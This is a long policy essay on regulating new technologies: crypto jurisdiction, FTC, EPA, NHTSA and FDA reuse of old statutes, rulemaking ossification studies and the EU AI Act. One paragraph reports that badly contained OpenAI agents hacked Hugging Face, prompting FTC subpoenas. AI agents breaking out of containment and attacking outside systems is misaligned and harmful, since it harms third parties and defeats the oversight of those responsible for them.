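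Only a statute could change how the SEC and the CFTC divide jurisdiction over crypto. The Clarity Act, which passed the House in 2025, would have formally divided crypto between them and given the larger share to the CFTC. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that critics suspect the industry wanted the CFTC as its regulator because it is far smaller than the SEC, which crypto executives deny. Coinbase's vice chair argued that tens of millions of Americans were buying products without clear oversight.

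On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the Clarity Act, which needed 60 votes. All the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns* reported that Democrats thought its ethics provisions were too weak. PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) reported that banks and exchanges then turned back to the agencies for answers.

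The bill was more than 600 pages long, and its definitions would have been harder to update than the agencies' March interpretation. Without the bill, policy can change with each president, as it did between Biden and Trump.

The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, considers passage unlikely and cites reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill with more investor protection.

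## Regulators that stretched old mandates to new technologies

The Howey test has covered new kinds of investment since 1946 because it describes how a scheme works rather than naming particular assets. Several American agencies have mandates worded just as broadly, and have applied a 1914 law to stolen computer data, a 1966 law to driving software, and a 1970 law to greenhouse gases. Mandates that assume little about technology have less in them to go out of date, so these cases count against the lock-in argument, although some of the results have been fragile.

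### Unfair practices and stolen data

When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it banned "unfair methods of competition" and deliberately left them undefined. A Senate committee had reasoned that even if the law listed twenty unfair practices, "it would be quite possible to invent others". As the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit recounts in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), early court decisions limited the phrase to practices that hurt competitors, so in 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which protects consumers too.

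When companies started to collect personal data online, the FTC first relied on its power over "deceptive" practices, arguing that a company that broke its own privacy policy had misled its customers. This theory did not cover companies that made no promises, and in 2000 the FTC acknowledged to Congress that it generally could not require companies to adopt fair privacy policies. Poor security was easier to fit into the statute because customers lost money when hackers stole their card numbers. The FTC started bringing cases over weak security in 2005 and had brought more than 50 by 2015, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Nearly all the companies settled, so for ten years no appeals court ruled on whether the FTC had this power.

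The hotel company Wyndham challenged the FTC's authority over cybersecurity under the 1914 FTC Act. Hackers had broken into Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC alleged that hotels stored card numbers in readable text and that one system had "micros" as both its username and its password. Wyndham argued that Congress could not have meant the Act to cover cybersecurity, because it had since passed narrower laws on particular kinds of data. The Third Circuit disagreed. Those laws ordered the FTC to write rules or gave it extra powers, so Congress had good reason to pass them even if the FTC already had some authority. The court also held that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute meant, but not of specific security standards.

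By then the statute contained a test for unfairness, the result of an earlier, failed attempt by the FTC to stretch its mandate. In 1978 the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked it as a "great national nanny", as Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls, and Congress curbed its powers. The FTC then narrowed its definition of unfairness in 1980, and Congress put that definition into law in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Card fraud easily meets that test, so the narrower definition probably did little to hinder the FTC in the Wyndham case.

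The FTC lost its next important data security case. An employee of LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed the records of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a reasonable security programme. In 2018 a federal appeals court assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair but threw out the order. Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) explains that the order prohibited no specific conduct and demanded an overhaul to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) noted that the court would have accepted a narrower order, such as one requiring a programme to stop employees from installing outside software. The FTC has written more detailed orders since then. A statute can therefore leave out technical specifics, but the agency still has to supply them in its orders to companies,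 and those specifics can also become outdated.

The FTC suffered a larger loss in 2021, when the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that section 13(b) of its Act did not let it go directly to a federal court to recover money for consumers. The FTC had used that route to win $1.27 billion from Scott Tucker, whose companies made deceptive payday loans. Section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, which are orders to do something or stop doing it. Appeals courts had long agreed that it also allowed refunds, until one reversed its position in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC can still seek refunds in court, but it must first complete its own administrative case and then meet further conditions, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The House voted within months to restore the lost power,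 but the bill did not pass the Senate.

The FTC's treatment of AI has depended on who leads the agency. In December 2024 it banned Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. It cancelled the order a year later under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* points out that the original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a fake review, and concludes that the ban burdened innovation without protecting anybody. The legal criticism has some force, because the statutory test is whether injury is likely. But the FTC was also following a White House instruction to review its past AI orders, and a lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit counted more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any previous year.

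By autumn 2026 Ferguson was using the same law against the largest AI developers. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* connects the change to an incident in which badly contained OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ferguson said in September that existing law was enough for now and that companies are responsible for what their agents do. The FTC needed no new statute to open an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported the first formal demands in October.

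The FTC has also tried to use its mandate against "deceptive" practices to counter other regulators. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which companies that steer a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. An agency with a broadly worded mandate can use it to regulate a new technology or to undermine other regulators' rules for it.

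### Greenhouse gases as an "air pollutant"

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set emission standards for "any air pollutant" from new vehicles if the agency judges that the pollutant contributes to pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. The Act defines a pollutant as almost any substance that enters the outdoor air, and its definition of welfare includes effects on climate. Congress wrote most of this language in 1970 with smog and lead in mind.

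The EPA's top lawyer concluded in 1998 that these words covered carbon dioxide, but in 2003, under President George W. Bush, the agency decided that they did not and rejected a petition to regulate vehicles' greenhouse gases. Massachusetts and other states sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by 5 votes to 4 in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The majority accepted that the drafters might not have foreseen global warming, but thought they had chosen broad language to keep the Act from becoming obsolete. After the ruling, the EPA could refuse to act only for reasons connected to the science or the statute.

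In December 2009, under President Obama, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endangered health and welfare. It issued vehicle standards the next year, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012.

Other parts of the Act were harder to apply to carbon dioxide because they set fixed thresholds. A factory or power plant needed a permit if it emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the programme and type of plant. Only big polluters emit that much soot or sulphur dioxide, but an office block with a large boiler can emit that much carbon dioxide. The EPA estimated that construction permits would rise from about 800 to 82,000 a year, and the number of sites needing an operating permit from under 15,000 to 6.1 million.

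The agency tried to fix this by rule, raising the thresholds for greenhouse gases to 75,000 or 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not change numbers Congress had written into the statute. Sites would no longer need permits because of greenhouse gases alone. The EPA could still require controls at sites that needed permits for other pollutants, and these produced about 83% of the greenhouse gases from all such stationary sources. The EPA therefore lost little in practice, but the Act's thresholds could not be stretched to fit greenhouse gases as its definition of "air pollutant" had been. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court also rejected the EPA's attempt to use the Act to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal.

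On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded the 2009 finding and repealed the vehicle standards that rested on it. In its 2025 proposal, the agency had argued mainly that the Act's vehicle provision covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, not through global climate change. Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that a coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged the decision in March, and that this case and another, over the partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants, were still pending on 19 November.

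The finding had lasted a little over sixteen years. Its future depends partly on how quickly the courts act. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, a commentary hostile to the finding, Menton (2026) complained in July that the court had not scheduled the main arguments and might leave the matter to the next president. If the challengers win, the finding comes back. If the courts adopt the EPA's narrower reading as the best one, *Loper Bright* would prevent a later administration from simply changing it back, and only Congress could restore the power. An agency that gives up part of its mandate on legal grounds may therefore give it up for its successors too.

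### Recalls for software that drives

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars under a 1966 law that does not require approval before sale. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for such things as brakes and lights. They must also tell the agency and owners about any safety defect and, since 1974, repair it free of charge. The law defines a defect loosely, to include any defect in "performance, construction, a component, or material".

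In a 1975 decision against General Motors, a court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including failures caused by misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced that its authority over defects covered software and automated driving, and it warned companies to plan for drivers who would misuse such systems.

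NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after several cars using the system had hit parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert. In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars by sending them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. The agency opened a second inquiry four months later because crashes had continued. Its old power let it act on a technology that did not exist in 1966, but did not give staff a quick way to tell whether a software repair worked.

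The 1966 law also lets NHTSA demand information, and in June 2021 the agency used this power to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance. The order applied if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash, and companies had to report the more serious crashes within a day. NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 amendment extended the one-day deadline to five days, removed damage below $1,000 from the reporting requirement, and exempted driver-assistance crashes whose only reportable consequence was that a car needed towing. Such changes would probably have taken years if the reporting rules had been in a statute, but a later administration can also easily loosen rules set by an agency order.

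The reporting order did help expose a serious failure. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had struck her. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports. It later recalled its fleet and paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, a very small fraction of what General Motors had spent on the company. The reports are less useful for comparing companies, because the order does not require them to report how many miles their fleets drive.

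NHTSA's detailed standards were much harder to stretch than its power over defects. In 2016 it told Google that it would treat the software of a fully self-driving car as the "driver" where its standards used that word. But the braking standard required a foot control, and the agency said it would need a formal rule change to drop that requirement. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026) reported that NHTSA was moving to make that change. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reported that in October the agency proposed further equipment rules, including cyan lights, for cars that can only drive themselves.

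Recalls also come only after something has gone wrong. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported that NHTSA's head said in July 2026 that self-driving cars showed a "clear pattern" of getting in the way of emergency vehicles. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described plans for federal requirements on how such cars behave. This work is at an early stage. According to the entry in the federal regulatory agenda, published by OMB, the White House budget office, NHTSA intends to ask the public how it could assess automated driving with objective, practicable and repeatable tests.

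### Medical software and the limits of "device"

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has succeeded in stretching its mandate in some areas and failed in others. Since 1976 its statute has defined a medical device as an "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance" or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The definition depends on what a product is for, so the FDA could apply it to software without a new law. In 2018 it authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image. By mid-2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI.

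The legal definition of a medical device soon covered too much. Read literally, it could include a phone app that reminded people to take their medicine. The FDA said in 2013 that it would not enforce the law against many low-risk apps, but this statement was not legally binding. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition, including fitness apps and most electronic health records.

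Congress also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. This condition is a proxy for whether the doctor is really making the decision. It suited programs that applied published guidelines, but it is hard to apply to a large AI model whose reasoning even its developer cannot fully explain. The amendment that fixed the old definition therefore also relied on a guess about future technology. The FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly in 2022 and more broadly in January 2026.

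Updates caused the other problem, because a company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is manageable for a hip implant, but developers may want to retrain an AI model several times a year. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot programme to test whether it could assess a software company's general practices and then review its products more lightly. It concluded in 2022 that it could not adopt this approach without new legislation.

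### Changes approved in advance

Congress passed a narrower remedy in December 2022. A company can now include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without another review. The FDA had already accepted a few such plans, and the law gave them a clear legal basis.

Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans and expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Under FDA guidance, its plan would have three parts:

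1. A description of the changes. The company will retrain the model on images from new scanners, for the same purpose and the same kinds of patient.
2. A protocol for making and testing them. On images it has not seen before, the retrained model must find at least 92% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy scans.
3. An assessment of their impact. Retraining might make the model worse on older scanners, so the company will test those separately.

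If a retrained model finds 94% of bleeds and passes the other tests, the company can release it at once. If it finds 90%, the company has to keep the old version or seek a new review. The company would also need a new review before releasing a model that detects tumours, since that is a different use.

These plans let the FDA check a product's update method once instead of checking every update. The numbers in a plan apply to one product, so a poor choice does much less damage than a poor threshold in a statute. But a company can list only the changes it foresees, and reviewers have to judge the tests before they see any results. The approach suits software with one stated purpose, but it would be hard to use for a general-purpose AI model, because the developer often discovers what a new version can do only after training it.

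The FDA failed when it applied its definitions to borderline cases. In 1996 it claimed that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. The Supreme Court rejected this by 5 votes to 4 in 2000. As the Third Circuit later summarised the case, the FDA had denied for decades that it had such authority, and Congress had passed six tobacco laws in the meantime. If cigarettes were devices, the FDA would also have had to ban them, which Congress clearly did not intend. Congress gave the agency power over tobacco in 2009. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule that treated tests designed and run inside a single laboratory as devices. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, relying partly on *Loper Bright*, because it considered such tests a professional service and not an article.

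### What the successful stretches had in common

| Agency | Old wording | New use | Courts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | "Unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Data security | Upheld the power in 2015, rejected a vague order in 2018 and cut remedies in 2021 | In use, with weaker remedies |
| EPA | "Any air pollutant" | Greenhouse gases from vehicles | Accepted the wording in 2007 and the finding in 2012 | Rescinded by the agency, with lawsuits pending |
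| NHTSA | Safety "defect" | Automated driving | Have hardly tested it | In use, with looser reporting since 2025 |
| FDA | Medical "device" | Software and AI | Rejected claims over cigarettes in 2000 and laboratory tests in 2025 | In use, after amendments in 2016 and 2022 |

In each case, the wording that regulators could apply to new technologies described a harm or a purpose. They could not stretch the tonnage threshold in the Clean Air Act, the foot pedal requirement in a braking standard, or a remedy provision that mentioned only injunctions. Nevada's definition of driverless cars had the same problem because it required satellite positioning.

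Except for the EPA, the agencies mostly worked case by case. That difference made the FTC's position on data security harder to reverse than the EPA's on greenhouse gases. A new FTC majority can cancel one settlement, as it did with Rytr, but dozens of others remain and companies have already changed their practices. The EPA based all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles on one finding, so it could remove them all in a single rule.

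These agencies could all also demand information before they had detailed rules for the new technology. This power matters a great deal for AI, because an agency that receives crash reports or internal documents can learn where its mandate no longer fits. The burden of supplying that information is easiest to justify when lawmakers drafting an early law would otherwise have to guess.

The flexibility left companies uncertain about what the law required. A business that wanted to know what security the FTC expected in 2010 had to read settlements with other companies, which bound nobody else and which no court had reviewed on appeal. Consumers were also left with weak remedies, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. It can seek a fine when a company breaks an earlier order, which is why Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019.

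### Wording, skill or politics

Broad wording was necessary in all four cases, but the EPA's history shows that it was not enough. In 1998 the agency held that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases from cars. It reversed that view in 2003, returned to it in 2009 and rejected it again in 2026. The relevant wording of the act stayed the same over that period, but control of the White House changed before each reversal.

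The FTC's skill in choosing cases made some difference. It started with companies that had broken their own promises, built up ten years of settlements, and then defended its power against a hotel chain that had used an easily guessed password. LabMD was a worse choice. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy called it a weak case that the FTC had many opportunities to drop. But skill could not have saved the $1.27 billion award once the Supreme Court read section 13(b) literally.

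Political tolerance best explains which stretched mandates lasted. The FTC began its data security cases under President Bush and continued them under presidents of both parties. NHTSA has investigated driving software under Obama, Trump and Biden. Few voters or politicians object in principle to punishing hotels for careless data security or recalling faulty cars. Greenhouse gas rules threatened whole industries, and the parties disagreed about whether they should exist at all. AI regulation has become more like greenhouse gas regulation in these respects since 2023, so an election may well end an AI mandate even if its wording is broad enough to cover new technology.

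These cases also involved harms that the old laws already recognised, such as fraud, crashes and disease. The FTC must show likely injury to consumers, and NHTSA usually waits for a pattern of failures. Neither approach suits a model that has harmed nobody but could help someone build a biological weapon. An agency might call the release of such a model unfair because injury is "likely", but it would have to persuade a court without any past example of such harm.

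Finally, cases where an old mandate was not stretched are harder to find than cases where it was. We know about the EPA's refusal in 2003 because several states had the money and the legal standing to sue. When an agency's lawyers privately decide that a new technology falls outside the statute, there is usually no order, lawsuit or headline. Agencies also tend to stretch a mandate when they expect to win. So even if they won most of the cases that reached court, old mandates might still fail to cover most of the new technologies that needed them.

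## What studies of many rules show about freezing and revision

American federal agencies issue more than two thousand rules a year, and the few that reach the Supreme Court are unusual. Researchers have measured how long agencies take to write rules, how often they amend them, and whether official reviews change anything. By these measures, agencies appear less frozen than the best-known cases suggest, though many of the changes are small.

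### How fast agencies write rules

McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that procedure and outside review had ossified rulemaking. If he was right, we would expect agencies to issue fewer rules, take longer over each, abandon more proposals and rely more on guidance.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions against 2,792 proposals that the Department of the Interior published for comment between 1950 and 1990. The department's work ranges from mining to endangered species. Its main agencies existed throughout the period, which let Yackee and Yackee compare the years before 1976 with the supposedly ossified years that followed.

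| Measure | Before 1976 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals a year (from 1955) | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules a year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Share of proposals that became final | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final within about 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

Only the prediction of delay held up clearly. Some of the delay came from a new kind of decision, the many contested listings that the Fish and Wildlife Service had to make under the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The service still finished nearly all its other proposals within a year. None of the eleven Interior officials whom Yackee and Yackee interviewed in 2010 thought guidance could replace rules, mainly because courts deferred to rules much more. That reason has weakened since *Loper Bright*.

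The study has large limitations, most of which Yackee and Yackee acknowledge. They measured time from the published proposal, so they missed the years of drafting beforehand. They could not count the rules that officials never proposed because they expected trouble, and they gave minor and major rules equal weight. McGarity told them that they had tested the wrong claim, since the thesis was that rulemaking is worse than it should be, not worse than it used to be. The law professor Richard Pierce, in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, proposed judging delay by the views of people who know the agencies' work, many of whom consider delay a serious problem. Their experience is useful evidence, but officials are not neutral about procedures that constrain them.

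Broader studies agree with the Interior data. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might even speed rules up, though perhaps not those pending for a long time. The data begin after ossification had supposedly set in, so they cannot be used to compare rulemaking before and after it. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and again found many rules and little delay, but these findings rely on the leaders' accounts of their own agencies. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

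Technical safety rules can take much longer. Congress's auditors reported in 2012 that major workplace standards issued by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average, counting the work before the proposal, and that one had taken 19 years. A binding rule on testing advanced AI would be technical, and rich companies would probably contest it, so seven years may be a better guide than Interior's one or two.

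### How often agencies amend their rules

Lock-in depends less on how quickly agencies make new rules than on what happens to old ones. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2016) traced 183 rules in four programmes at the EPA, OSHA and the FCC from the mid-1970s onwards. The agencies had revised 73% of them at least once, publishing 462 revisions in all. The EPA had revised 88 of its 102 rules, while OSHA and the FCC had revised slightly more than half of theirs.

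Many revisions were tiny, such as when OSHA changed "of" to "or" in a table. But a small edit can matter. When OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in a standard for concrete work, it apparently turned advice into a legal duty. Other revisions were very large, and OSHA made 189 changes to one rule over time. Agencies may skip public comment on minor changes, so patching a rule is much easier than replacing it.

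Frequent revision is therefore compatible with lock-in. The NRC amended its reactor rules many times while keeping the assumption that reactors are cooled by water. Wagner and colleagues counted changes, but did not measure whether a rule's central assumption had failed or how long the agency took to fix it. They also caution that agencies often revise rules in response to complaints, which favours well-organised groups. An AI developer will complain about a test that wastes its money, but has no reason to complain about one that dangerous models pass too easily.

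### Reviews that the law requires

Since 1980, section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required agencies to review rules that significantly affect many small businesses within ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reexamining Rules* describes confusion about what the section means. Some agencies argued that they had nothing to review because the burden on small businesses came from the statute a rule implemented, not from the rule itself.

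GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) examined more than 1,300 reviews that selected agencies completed from 2001 to 2006. It found that mandatory reviews most often led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to action more often. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2014) found that almost all the analyses completed under a newer programme had led to changed rules or other action. This may be because agencies under the newer programme mainly picked rules they already wanted to change. If so, the high rate of action does not show that reviewing caused the changes. A review that leads to no change, meanwhile, may have found that the rule was sound.

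Official totals can also overstate what a programme has achieved. By January 2009 the White House budget office counted 69 of 76 priority reforms as complete, but the Mercatus Center's *Perspectives on Retrospective Review and Analysis* points out that these included guidance documents and an "internal issue paper".

A 2021 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, drew on interviews with agency staff. Some of them called section 610 reviews a check-box activity, and OSHA was still working through its first round four decades after the law passed. But every agency could point to some reviews that had improved rules, usually where the science or technology was changing. The EPA coped better with its five-year reviews of air quality standards once it had staff working on them continuously. The Federal Aviation Administration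 (FAA) watches for repeated requests for the same exemption, such as those for drones, as a sign that a rule is out of date.

*Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* found that American reviews of existing rules almost always cover one rule at a time and are done by the agency that wrote it. An agency reviewing a rule this way can find an obsolete number in it, but is much less likely to conclude that its own jurisdiction is wrong, a problem only the legislature could fix.

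### Laws with an end date

A law with a sunset clause expires if the legislature does nothing. There seems to be no general count of how often legislatures let such laws lapse, renew them unchanged or revise them, but there are examples of all three. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006.

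Texas gives most of its state agencies an end date. Since 1977 it has abolished more than 90 agencies after several hundred reviews, but it moved the work of about half of those to other agencies. End dates are weaker at the federal level, where Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisation expires. It gave such programmes more than $500 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The CFTC, for example, kept operating after its authorisation expired in 2013.

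An end date can still improve the review that precedes it. According to ACUS, the Department of Agriculture puts substantial effort into reviewing programmes that Congress must renew in the Farm Bill, because they could otherwise end. Some programmes are more at risk of ending than others, and examples like these cannot show how well a typical sunset clause would work.

### Growth and two large repeals

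The stock of federal rules has grown. *Patience is still a virtue in the regulatory process*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, reports that the Code of Federal Regulations grew from 70,792 pages in 1975 to 171,943 in 2015. The number of restrictions in the code rose from about 600,000 in the late 1970s to more than a million in 2014. These figures count against the idea that agencies can hardly act, but they are weaker evidence that regulation only tightens. The NRC's Part 53 added text to the code by giving reactor companies a more flexible option, and a net total doesn't show any rules that agencies removed.

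Estimates suggest that the costs of different kinds of regulation moved in opposite directions. *Regulation and the Macroeconomy* (Dawson, 2002) cites an estimate that the total cost of regulation fell from $433 billion in 1977 to $371 billion in 1988 because industry-specific regulation became cheaper. Over the same period, the EPA estimated that the cost of environmental regulation rose from $41 billion to $86 billion. If the two estimates are comparable, the cost of all other regulation fell by about $107 billion.

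Airlines and trucking were a large part of that change. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938, when the airline industry was young, and let it control routes and fares. The board admitted no new major airlines in the next forty years. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside its control and charged much less, so critics could compare their fares with those the board set. The economist Alfred Kahn, who became the board's chairman in 1977, began loosening its rules before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978. That law set dates for the board's powers to end, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

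Congress put trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1935. In 1980, Congress opened most of the business to new companies, and the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years. The commission lasted until the end of 1995, when a smaller board took over its remaining work.

Both cases show that a legislature can undo a mandate that companies profit from, and even close the agency. But the airline mandate had lasted 40 years and the trucking mandate 45, about as long as the NRC took to replace its assumption about water. Congress also kept the safety rules, and the FAA continued to certify aircraft and pilots, so these repeals are good evidence about controls on prices and entry but not about safety regulation. An AI licensing scheme could combine safety regulation with control of entry if its safety requirements also kept new developers out.

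### When slow change helps an agency

*Sticky Regulations* (Nielson 2017) argues that ossification has a benefit its critics overlook. Suppose an agency wants carmakers to build electric cars, and a new factory takes ten years to pay for itself. The agency's leaders cannot bind their successors, so a carmaker may decide not to build the factory because it expects the next administration to drop the policy. If repeal requires a long procedure, the carmaker can rely on the rule for longer and has more reason to invest. Nielson concludes that an agency cannot have both long-term trustworthiness and short-term flexibility.

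Some events in President Trump's first term fit this argument. An article from the Cato Institute describes how courts blocked the administration from delaying Obama-era rules without public comment. One court stopped officials from reversing a methane rule, partly because they had skipped the required small-business analysis. Groups that had criticised such procedures then used them to defend existing rules.

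However, this protection may be too brief to matter. The FCC repealed its 2015 broadband rules in under three years. If Yackee and Yackee are right that agencies finish most proposals within a year or two, procedure does little to protect a ten-year investment. The benefit Nielson describes should therefore be largest for big, contested rules, where the problem McGarity describes is also worst.

A fast-moving technology makes the trade-off harder. Suppose a rule requires AI developers to protect their models from theft. A secure data centre costs $400 million and brings in an extra $80 million a year from customers who want that protection, so it takes five years to pay for itself. A developer that expects repeal after two years will not build the centre if those customers would then leave.

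Now suppose the rule also prescribes a security test that costs $20 million a year and stops being useful after 18 months. If the agency then needs three more years to replace the test, the developer wastes $60 million on it, and the regulator may wrongly believe the model is secure. Nielson's argument holds for the duty to prevent theft, because that duty should stay relevant for longer than the investment takes to pay off, but it does not hold for the test.

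### What nobody has measured

No study measures the share of institutions built early that later misfit their technology. The existing studies count rules, not institutions, and do not record how mature a technology was when its regulator received a mandate. A study that did could proceed as follows:

1. List technologies by a fixed criterion that ignores how regulation turned out, such as every technology that a tenth of households or companies had adopted in at least five rich countries since 1900.
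2. For each country, record whether the legislature gave an institution a mandate before that level of adoption, after it or never.
3. Have engineers and lawyers judge every five years whether the mandate's assumptions, jurisdiction and methods still fit, using criteria written in advance.
4. Record how long each misfit lasted, and what harm occurred while there was no institution.

Researchers could use survival analysis to handle misfits that were still uncorrected when the study ended, as medical trials do for patients still alive at the end. A harder problem is that governments may act early on technologies that look unusually dangerous or change unusually fast. Comparing the same technology across countries would help, although countries often copy one another's laws.

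The sample would probably be small. If 30 of 60 early mandates and 18 of 60 late ones fit poorly, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 37. Even a precise estimate of 20 points would not be enough to decide when to build. In the earlier worked model, which assumed a 5% yearly chance of correction, waiting was better only if the gap exceeded 30 points.

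## The EU AI Act as a test under way

Nobody has measured how often early mandates fail to suit the technology they govern, but the EU's AI Act is one case we can follow from the beginning. The European Commission proposed the law nineteen months before ChatGPT was released, and lawmakers rewrote part of it during negotiations. Since then, AI models have behaved in ways that neither version clearly covers.

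### What the 2021 proposal assumed

The Commission treated AI as a product with a purpose. Its design made four assumptions:

1. The company that makes an AI system decides what it is for before selling it.
2. That intended purpose determines the danger. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and a spam filter is not.
3. The company can test the system against its purpose before sale, and show that it is accurate, trained on suitable data and open to human oversight.
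4. The same company can carry most of the responsibility, because it controls the design and writes the instructions.

These assumptions suited most of the AI that regulators had dealt with by 2021. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. If a program predicts whether borrowers will repay, evaluators can compare its predictions with the outcomes of past loans. They know what to measure, they can limit the test to the inputs the program will receive, and other evaluators can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and evaluators can often learn little from its benchmark scores about how well it will do the work people give it.

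The Commission expected AI to change, so in its proposal it asked for powers to update the list of programming techniques that counted as AI and to add new high-risk uses within the areas the law named. Neither power would have helped with a model that had no particular intended use.

### The chapter added during negotiation

The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament tried several repairs before they settled on one.

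| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | A Council draft leaves general-purpose systems out unless somebody gives them a purpose the law covers |
| December 2022 | The Council's agreed position extends many high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow later |
| June 2023 | Parliament proposes separate duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable |

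ChatGPT came out a week before the Council adopted its position, but the Council had been drafting such duties since the spring of 2022, so the chatbot sped up a correction that had already begun.

Under the final chapter, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

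Something similar happened in China, which issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, five days before ChatGPT's release and had new measures on generative AI in force by August 2023. Neuillé (2025), in *The Chicken Or The Egg Of AI Regulation*, presents this as a striking case of a rule going out of date. But China responded in less than nine months, much faster than most of the American repairs described earlier, so the case is also evidence that an early mistake can be fixed quickly when an agency can issue new rules itself.

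### Systemic risk and who can redefine it

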